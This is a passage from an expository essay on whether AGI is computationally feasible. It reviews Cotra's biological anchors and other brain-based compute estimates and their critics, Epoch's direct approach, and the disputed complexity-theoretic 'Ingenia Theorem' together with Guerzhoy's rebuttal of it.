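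Blum and Rivest's own paper gives part of the explanation. Their theorem fixes the network in advance, and they pointed out that another network, or another way of encoding the inputs, might make the same examples easy to learn. For example, if the output unit of their network computes exclusive-or, training can still be NP-complete. But a single unit can classify the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and training that unit takes polynomial time. For 100 inputs, this adds about 5,000 more, which requires far less computation than an exponential search.

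Developers do something similar when they use far more units than the task seems to need. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that training is computationally hard for networks with many fewer units than training examples. It notes that this does not conflict with success in larger networks, for which polynomial-time algorithms can fit the data exactly. Developers also accept imperfect answers. A language model never predicts every token of its training text correctly, and its users do not need it to.

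*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) misidentifies the problem that Blum and Rivest's reduction starts from, but it sensibly concludes from their theorem that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect that anyone can find them with realistic resources. In 1988, this was a gap in the case for neural networks that only experiments could fill.

Extra units cannot fully explain why training succeeds, because a network can fit old examples without predicting new ones well. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) describes stronger results. Under assumptions from cryptography, no efficient algorithm always learns to predict new examples well, even if a small two-layer network generated the data and the learner may use any kind of model. Since training does succeed on photographs and text, those data must be easier than the hard cases in the proofs.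 Theorists have found some properties that would make them easier, but do not fully know which ones matter in practice.

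## Estimating the computation AGI needs from the human brain

No theory predicts how large a network must be, or how long it must train, to do what people can do, so some forecasters start from the human brain, the one system known to do it. They estimate how much computation the brain performs, use that to estimate how much a developer would need to create AGI, and project when somebody will be able to afford it. Estimates for the brain range from about 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, so the method has supported both optimists and sceptics.

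### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, whose task engineers had already programmed into robots. As Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

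10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ instructions per second by scaling up his estimate for the retina, since the brain is about 100,000 times as large. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and Moravec admitted that the extrapolation was risky.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a paper from the same period, Moravec predicted that cheap computers would reach this speed in the 2020s. He was right. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Moravec's forecast covered only the hardware, and AGI would also need a suitable program.

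Joe Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. One of his methods was to count the signals crossing the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 electrical spikes per second, and Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. After comparing this with other methods, he thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that matching it was unlikely to take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

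### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's figure is for running a brain-like system, but training one takes more computation. In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020), then also at Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP a developer would need to train a "transformative" model using the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, thinks it would probably have to be about as smart as a human, which makes it close to AGI.

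Cotra did not know which biological quantity was the right comparison, so she used six, called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
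| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

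For the three neural-network anchors, which matter most, Cotra multiplied three numbers:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per data point) × (data points)

Ajeya Cotra estimated that the model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. Such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and since larger networks need more data, training it would take about 10¹⁴ data points. The computation for each data point depends on the horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a business. Her medium horizon has a median of 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or about nine hours. Multiplying the FLOP per second by the horizon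 and the number of data points gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for training.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. If predicting words teaches a model most of what it needs for long projects, the short horizon applies. If the model has to practise a new skill over months, and needs many such attempts to learn it, training takes about ten million times as much computation.

The genome anchor assumes that developers could describe a brain as compactly as DNA does, in about 750 megabytes. Cotra doubted this. The mouse genome is about the same size as ours, so if the assumption were right, it should have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020 to train a model to learn new video games the way a mouse-sized brain might, and nobody had managed it.

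For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. At 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, this population would have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

The forecast also depends on cost. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together with the anchors, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the report, that many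 of the inputs were uncertain.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her own overall median to about 2040 without rebuilding the model. Her main reasons were that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, which is a lower requirement, and that short horizons now looked more plausible.

### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to test because developers have already passed its unadjusted value. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, has performed

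10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes of brain computation. They put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

GPT-4 could not do most of the cognitive work humans do, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra had expected this. She noted that GPT-3 had already been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, that babies may be born with useful knowledge about faces, objects and language, and that human technology usually takes far more resources to make than its natural counterpart. She therefore raised the anchor a thousandfold, to 10²⁷. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because they would presumably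 have trained such a profitable model already if it were that cheap. This raised the median to the 10²⁸ in the table. That is still 20 times the estimate for Grok 4, so her adjusted hypothesis remains untested.

Passing the anchor removes one objection to near-term AGI. In 2019 a sceptic could still point out that no machine had done as much computation in training as a person does while growing up. To say so now, the sceptic needs a much higher estimate of the brain's computation. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) gives Carlsmith's range as roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, and Grok 4's training used more than the top of that range. Even Carlsmith's higher figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives only 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period.

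Why people learn so much from so little remains unexplained. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) compares the computation needed to train a system with the computation needed to run it. The ratio of training to running computation is about ten million times lower for a brain than for an AGI extrapolated from current language models, and he has no good explanation for the difference. If someone found the brain's method of learning, the lifetime anchor could turn out to be about right.

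### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

In 2015 the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers published an essay arguing that the usual estimates for the brain are far too low. He held that a single neuron works more like a whole convolutional network, the kind of neural network engineers use on images, whereas Carlsmith later counted each spike at a synapse as at most 100 operations. A neuron's branches process signals before they reach the cell body, and proteins inside the cell change how it responds. Dettmers included this processing in his estimate of about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. He also expected supercomputers to improve more slowly, because large ones spend so much time moving data, and concluded that a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence grows beyond human control and understanding, was unlikely this century.

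At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a human lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, or about 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If Dettmers is right about the brain, developers have not come close to the lifetime anchor.

About five years later, Dettmers wrote that his opinion had not changed, and he now made the stronger claim that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers and that quantum computers offered the only real chance. (He made the physical case again in a 2025 essay.) But he defined AGI strictly, as a system that does not make silly mistakes a competent human would avoid. If AGI only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he wrote, his forecast would be about the same as that of another forecaster who expected AGI. So his impossibility claim does not apply to a system that outperforms most professionals but occasionally makes a silly mistake, which is roughly what the Forecasting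 Research Institute's definition allows.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gives the main reply to estimates of this kind. He argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could run it without simulating neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Simulating the calculator would give the same answer but take vastly more computation. Byrnes also cites the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. Reproducing it with perfect accuracy took a PC with a clock about 1,000 times faster than the console's, but less exact imitations had run the same games well enough on PCs only about eight times faster.

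Byrnes estimated that at most 10¹⁴ spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second and that one FLOP is enough for each, which gives an upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He thought a sensible implementation would need perhaps 100 times less. He put a 75% probability on a single RTX 4090 being enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times Byrnes's upper limit.

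Byrnes acknowledges that he gives no justification for his factor of 100. His figure also assumes an algorithm that nobody has found, so it does not estimate how much computation AGI would need with known methods. But the basic distinction is sound, and it is a strong reason not to use 10²¹ FLOP/s as a minimum. A language model with 100 billion parameters that writes 50 tokens a second performs about 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is a hundred-millionth of the computation that Dettmers attributes to the brain, yet the model writes faster than any person, so fluent writing evidently does not need most of that computation.

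### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected estimates of AGI's computing needs based on the brain. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the resources one uses do not determine what the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts.

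He also rejected the idea that better algorithms simply reduce the computation needed for the same training run at a steady rate. In an example that Alexander repeats, he imagined trying to play professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top professional in 2016. Cotra's halving times imply that ten years of research reduces the computation needed by roughly that factor. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to find ways to train deep networks, and 16 times more computing power would not have given them those methods.

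Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. Cotra asked when a brute-force method would become affordable. If someone finds a better method first, AGI comes sooner, which is why Epoch AI describes the brute-force date as a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky's objection therefore implies that the forecast is too late. He drew the same conclusion, arguing that if the existing approach would produce AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find another before then.

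The upper bound is less certain. Lin objects in *Biological Anchors external review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes one for AGI and that a computer could search efficiently. A developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still need to know which designs to search and what environment to test them in. This is a serious problem for the claim that AGI is likely by 2100, which relies on the anchors that require the most computation, but it matters less for the median estimate.

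Cotra's mixture of anchors drew criticism too. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman mainly objected to her "ecumenical" approach to the competing hypotheses. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to replace the count of nematodes with an estimate based on energy. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the nematode estimate casts doubt on all the others, because a method that produces one meaningless estimate may well produce more. Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon gives almost the same date. That shows the nematode estimate had little effect on the median, but it doesn't show that the medium horizon is right.

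### Epoch's direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method that makes no comparison with the brain. Their "direct approach" starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a language model's error from its parameter count and amount of training data. Some of the error is unavoidable because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest is the gap between the model and a perfect imitator of human text, and it shrinks as training compute grows.

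The gap determines how long a judge must read to tell the model's text from a human's. An ideal judge who wants odds of k to 1 needs about

tokens = ln k ÷ gap

For odds of 100 to 1, ln k is about 4.6, so an ideal judge could identify a model with a gap of 0.01 per token after about 460 tokens, or a page of text. A developer would need about 6 × 10³² FLOP to reach that gap, according to the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022. Doubling the length of text the judge needs would take about 90 times as much computation. Human judges are worse than ideal ones, so a model needs less computation to fool them.

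Barnett and Besiroglu argued that if no judge can tell a model's work from an expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper, the model can do the expert's job. The compute needed to train such a model is an upper bound on the compute needed to automate the job, since a model might do the job well without writing the way a human would.

It is doubtful that average error on general text can predict performance on expert work. Most of the text behind the scaling law is ordinary writing, and little of it records how a scientist reached a result. A model may close most of the average gap by getting better at predicting easy words and still fail on the few that require difficult thinking. The formula also has to hold at about a million times the compute of Grok 4. At that scale the gap of 0.01 is less than 1% of the unavoidable error, which DeepMind's fit put at 1.69, so a tiny mistake in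 the fit could greatly change the answer. The direct approach avoids the doubtful analogy with the brain but depends on this extrapolation, which is also doubtful but can at least be tested with larger training runs.

### Compute growth or algorithmic progress

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2025 check by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch AI to test the growth rates in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Both models came close on spending and the price of computation, though neither accounted for companies making their training runs longer. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. The models assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch's figure was 3.0.

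Growth in "effective compute" is growth in the amount of computation multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. In the models, it grew 3.6 times a year, but it actually grew 10.7 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap and the amount of computation for the rest.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the best image classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, to reach AlexNet's accuracy, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark, and nobody had a benchmark for transformative AI. Her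 reasoning was sensible, but later estimates for language models put the halving time at about eight months. Alexander attributes much of the difference to the choice of task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, while harder tasks still had a lot of room for improvement.

The date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor was 10¹¹ times higher. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it reaches the anchor in about 20 years, or by 2040. At a factor of 10.7, it takes under 11 years, which gives 2031. (Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth to slow and put some weight on anchors that required more compute.) Crox put Epoch's rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. The anchor, which the arguments about synapses and nematodes concerned,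 matters less than the growth rate, since making it a thousand times higher adds only about three years at the faster rate.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the claim that Cotra's model was sound apart from one bad number. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, little more than twice as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the one before. Much of the improvement came instead from letting models compute for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model had no term for. The essay considers this the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander agrees that it mattered but does not think it amounts to a new paradigm. A commenter on the essay adds that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, which would limit how far developers can push it. If the improvement happens only once, forecasters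 should not include it in an annual growth rate.

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say how wrong Cotra's median was. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still had a median of 2050 in spring 2026. The growth rates have been recorded up to 2025, and the 2030 result holds only if they continue. That depends on the supply of chips and power and on researchers' ideas.

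The model's range of dates was too narrow even given what Cotra knew in 2020. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noted before the data came in that one cause was Cotra's use of single numbers for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress. She fixed the rate that turned out to matter most, while letting the required computation vary over more than ten orders of magnitude.

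## The claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Cotra and the researchers at Epoch AI assumed that enough computation would produce AGI, and tried to estimate how much. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no realistic amount would be enough. Their theorem is that learning to behave like a human from examples is NP-hard, even for an engineer with perfect data. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy has replied that the proof concerns a much more general problem and leaves open whether learning human-like behaviour is intractable. He is right, and the reasons also show what a successful proof would need.

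Van Rooij and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system with human-like or human-level cognition that can use any of its beliefs to solve new problems of any kind. For example, a person can play chess, wonder why the opponent left angry, and later put the episode in a novel.

### Dr. Ingenia's advantages

The argument starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build AGI using machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The goal is an algorithm that, given a new situation, does something a person might do.

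Van Rooij and colleagues make the task as easy as they can:

- The samples are random and unbiased.
- The data contain no errors or irrelevant details.
- Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- The method needs only a slight chance of producing an algorithm that is slightly more human-like than random guessing.
- An algorithm that meets this standard exists.

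Real developers work with text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what circumstances. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for these developers.

The last condition follows from computationalism, the view that human thinking is a form of computation. Penrose denied this, but van Rooij and colleagues accept it for the sake of argument. They also allow that this computation may be fast. They claim that the difficulty lies in finding the right algorithm, and that it would remain even if the algorithm took no time to run.

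### The AI-by-Learning problem

To make the task precise, they encode every situation as a string of n bits and every behaviour as a string of some fixed length. Dr. Ingenia's computer has room for a program of size K. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most that size for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The symbols have the following meanings:

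- s is a situation drawn at random from D, the distribution that the samples come from, and Pr is the probability over such draws.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a human might display in situation s. The left side is therefore the probability that the algorithm does something a human might do.
- |Bₛ| / |B| is the same probability for an algorithm that picks a behaviour at random. The proof assumes that the number of human behaviours is the same in every situation.
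- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat random choice.

The method may also fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, but for large n each must be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which a human might display 10 in any given situation. Choosing at random would be human-like 1% of the time. If n is 100 and both margins are 1/n², an algorithm passes if it is human-like 1.01% of the time, and a method passes if it produces such an algorithm once in 10,000 attempts.

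### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable according to a 2022 result by the theorist Shuichi Hirahara. The solver receives a number k and an unlimited supply of random n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. The solver also has a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly.
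2. No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts the labels with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case is tiny, about 10⁻³⁰ when c is ½ and n is 10,000. The solver therefore has to distinguish a case where some short program predicts the labels perfectly from one where no short program does noticeably better than random guessing.

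These cases are very different, and with unlimited time the solver could tell them apart by trying every short program on the data. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of just 1,000 bits (125 bytes), far too many to try. The difficulty is finding a program that fits the data, not getting enough examples. If a perfect program of that length exists, any program of the same length that fits 70,000 random examples is almost certainly right at least 99% of the time.

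Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem:

1. Suppose that a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its two labels as the only possible behaviours, and set K equal to k. Only one of the two labels is right for each string, so random choice succeeds half the time.
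3. Run M many times on the labelled strings, and test every program it produces on fresh ones.
4. Keep the program that did best. If it is clearly right more than half the time, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If there is a perfect program, each run of M has some chance of producing a program that beats ½ by a detectable margin, and enough runs make success nearly certain. If one run in 10,000 succeeds on average, the chance that 50,000 runs all fail is below 1%. If no short program beats ½ by that margin, M cannot produce one that does. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability and in polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M does not exist, and call this the Ingenia Theorem.

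Because the procedure uses random samples and is occasionally wrong, the contradiction depends on a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The assumption is that no fast method can solve every problem in NP, even if it is allowed to make random choices and occasional errors. Most experts believe this too.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues that nobody can build AGI with realistic resources, though it does not claim that AGI is impossible in principle. It concludes that anything developers produce "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it.

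The argument also applies to existing systems. The researchers argue that because every current model was trained within months, none can have solved an intractable problem, and each must be wrong in exponentially many situations. They call such systems "decoys". They expect a decoy to look human in casual use but fail rigorous tests, and they cite studies of vision, speech and language in which this happened. They also do not think that developers could build a mind in parts, because making the parts and putting them together in reasonable time would be a fast way to make the whole, which their argument rules out.

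They also argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They treat building AGI as a search through possible programs, and argue that anyone who says the search is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure that provably finds the program. It is fair to demand such a proof from someone who says "inevitable", and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has one, but a forecast doesn't need one. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder is a statement about probability, which he can defend with evidence that falls well short of proof. Chip designers likewise expect a SAT solver to check their next circuit, though no theorem guarantees that it will.

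### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The main objection, made in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), is that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution of labelled strings the Perfect-vs-Chance instance contains, and those strings need not have anything to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on them, so step 2 of the reduction does not work for a method that learns only human behaviour.

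The appendix to the proof requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but the theorem then concerns learning any pattern that a fast program could produce. Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some of these patterns can't be learned efficiently. Cryptographic results on neural networks from 2014 also show this.

The theorem shows that for every fast method there is some distribution on which it fails. Van Rooij and colleagues need a different statement, that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares inferring the second statement from the first to calling a particular formula hard to satisfy because SAT is NP-complete. Formulas with at most two variables per clause are also instances of SAT, but they are always easy to solve.

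Guerzhoy also shows that the proof applies to tasks that computers can already do. Nothing in it is specific to humans, so one can replace the situations with photographs and the behaviours with the names of the objects in them. The same argument then implies that learning to classify ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned to classify in 2012, is intractable. Because one could reply that AlexNet's developers somehow achieved something intractable, Guerzhoy also gives a simpler task, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The argument would make that intractable too, although a beginner can program it in a few lines.

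On social media, van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions from which a fast program could draw samples, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes far too little. A fast program can label strings using a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input until the output looks random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles this. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Photographs contain objects made of parts, and chess players make legal moves.

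The theorem's low standard was meant to strengthen it, but it also makes it easy to see that the result does not carry over to human behaviour. Suppose a behaviour is a written reply of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and the space. There are about 10¹⁴³ such replies, nearly all of them gibberish, so choosing at random would almost never produce one that a person would write. A program that gave a plausible reply to one message in a thousand would do far better than chance, and current chatbots do far better than that, even when the message is many pages long. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing systems fail this standard, but the studies they cite show models making mistakes that people would not make, which is different from doing no better than chance. They could reply that the inequality has to hold as n grows without limit, but people never face situations of unlimited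 length.

A more basic difficulty is that intractability is a property of large families of problems, and human behaviour is a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human-like behaviour. A method that ignores the data and simply prints that program solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost at once, provided that K is large enough to hold the program. Nobody knows what the program is, but a problem is intractable only if no fast method for it exists, known or unknown, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method. On the paper's own assumptions, then, learning the one distribution of human behaviour is tractable in the technical sense, however hard it may be for engineers. The proof depends on the whole family of efficiently sampleable distributions for its result.

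### Barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible. He considers whether someone could mend the proof, and finds several obstacles.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because it would have to reduce Perfect-vs-Chance, or some other hard problem, to the problem of learning from human data, and nobody can prove anything about data described only in words. One could instead try to prove that human behaviour is so varied that it is "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy would find such a proof highly interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not offer one. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) suggests one possible definition for language. A system's writing would count as human-level if people, including experts who check its facts and reasoning, could not distinguish it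 from a person's in any context. He adds that not all sceptics would accept this definition. It also relies on human judges, which makes it hard to use in a proof.

A more promising way to repair the argument would be to show that some human behaviour is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour therefore includes the results of following algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that no efficient learner can predict from examples. In 2014, the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round of a cryptographic hash function with pencil and paper in about 17 minutes. An efficient learner that saw only the inputs and final results of such calculations could not predict the results of new ones.

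But Guerzhoy points out that people have little working memory and usually write down the intermediate steps. Learning may become much easier if the data include those steps, and the task may stop being interesting if they don't. He gives the example of someone who encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message. No human or machine can predict the encrypted text without the pad, so failing to predict it isn't a shortcoming of machines. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or only well-known ones and slight variations on them. The hash function that Shirriff computed is a published standard, so a language model can learn it from the code instead of guessing it from examples. A repaired proof would therefore have to rely on human behaviour that an AGI would need and that is hard to learn even from complete data.

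The remaining obstacle is inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. It matters because of the no-free-lunch theorems, which critics of machine learning often cite. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the labels of seven. Two labellings of all eight fit what it has seen, one with 0 for the last input and one with 1, so any prediction is right in exactly one of the two. For any number of inputs, averaged over all possible labellings, every method does only as well as guessing on inputs it has not seen.

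Brcic and Yampolskiy include these theorems in their survey of impossibility results, alongside work on settings where some methods do have a general advantage. The theorems give every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings are patternless noise. A method that favours real-world patterns can predict real data much better than guessing, although it does worse on noise, which nobody needs to predict. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small detectors across the whole image, so a network that has learned to recognise an ear in one corner of a photograph can recognise it in another. This would not help if the pixels were scrambled.

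The Ingenia Theorem does not rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, since it limits the learner's time and includes cases where a short program predicts every label. But a proof about human behaviour would have to rule out every inductive bias a developer might use, including any that suits human behaviour unusually well. According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but a developer who chooses a convolutional network has already made such an assumption.

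Theorists have not managed this kind of analysis even for much simpler cases. Guerzhoy, in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, notes that there is no formal account of what makes a SAT solver good. Logical formulas are exactly defined, so if theorists cannot yet do this for them, they are a long way from doing it for human behaviour.

### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in 2026 in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. In the preprint, they tell psychologists that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They also warn against replacing human participants in experiments with AI systems, and against treating such systems as theories of the mind. Those warnings don't depend on the theorem. A model that predicts what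 people do may not explain it, just as tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

They do not answer Guerzhoy's objection, which he had published in late 2024 and which has since appeared in the journal that printed the theorem. But they narrow the claim in a footnote, writing that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense", although they may do so on "well-circumscribed tasks". They also softened the wording after the preprint, where they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably. In the published article, they wrote that such systems cannot "realistically" do so in a domain-general way.

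The footnote fits the evidence better than the original claim because it is consistent with results on ImageNet, but the proof does not support the distinction. The task in Perfect-vs-Chance is to give a string of bits one of two labels, which is about as narrowly defined as a task can be, and the reduction never uses the breadth of human cognition. If the theorem does not rule out a machine learning one narrow human task, it needs a further premise about breadth to rule out a machine learning many. Van Rooij and Guest may believe, as many cognitive scientists have, that breadth is what makes cognition hard, but that belief does not come from the proof.

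### What a valid proof would have to show

A valid proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable would have to define a family of learning problems that includes human behaviour and whose other members resemble it in the ways that matter. It would then have to show that typical members of the family are hard, because a few hard cases could all be unlike human behaviour. No such proof exists, and nobody has shown the opposite. Guerzhoy classifies the argument as a claim about learnability, meaning that a suitable program may exist and run fast, but nobody could find it from a feasible amount of data. He finds that many other sceptical arguments about language models amount to the same claim when stated precisely.

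The proof would also have to give the learner everything that developers have. Dr. Ingenia only receives examples, while developers can also ask people questions, let a model try things and tell it whether it succeeded. This can make learning much easier. In 1987 Dana Angluin gave a fast method for learning any finite automaton, a simple kind of machine, by asking questions about it. Learning the same machines from random examples alone is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

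Under AI-by-Learning, a machine is rewarded for doing what a human might do, so a chess program gets no credit for finding moves no human would consider. Anthropic and the Forecasting Research Institute both define AGI by how well it does the work rather than how closely it resembles a person. A proof that machines cannot imitate people would not rule out AGI in that sense, unless imitation were the only way to build it.

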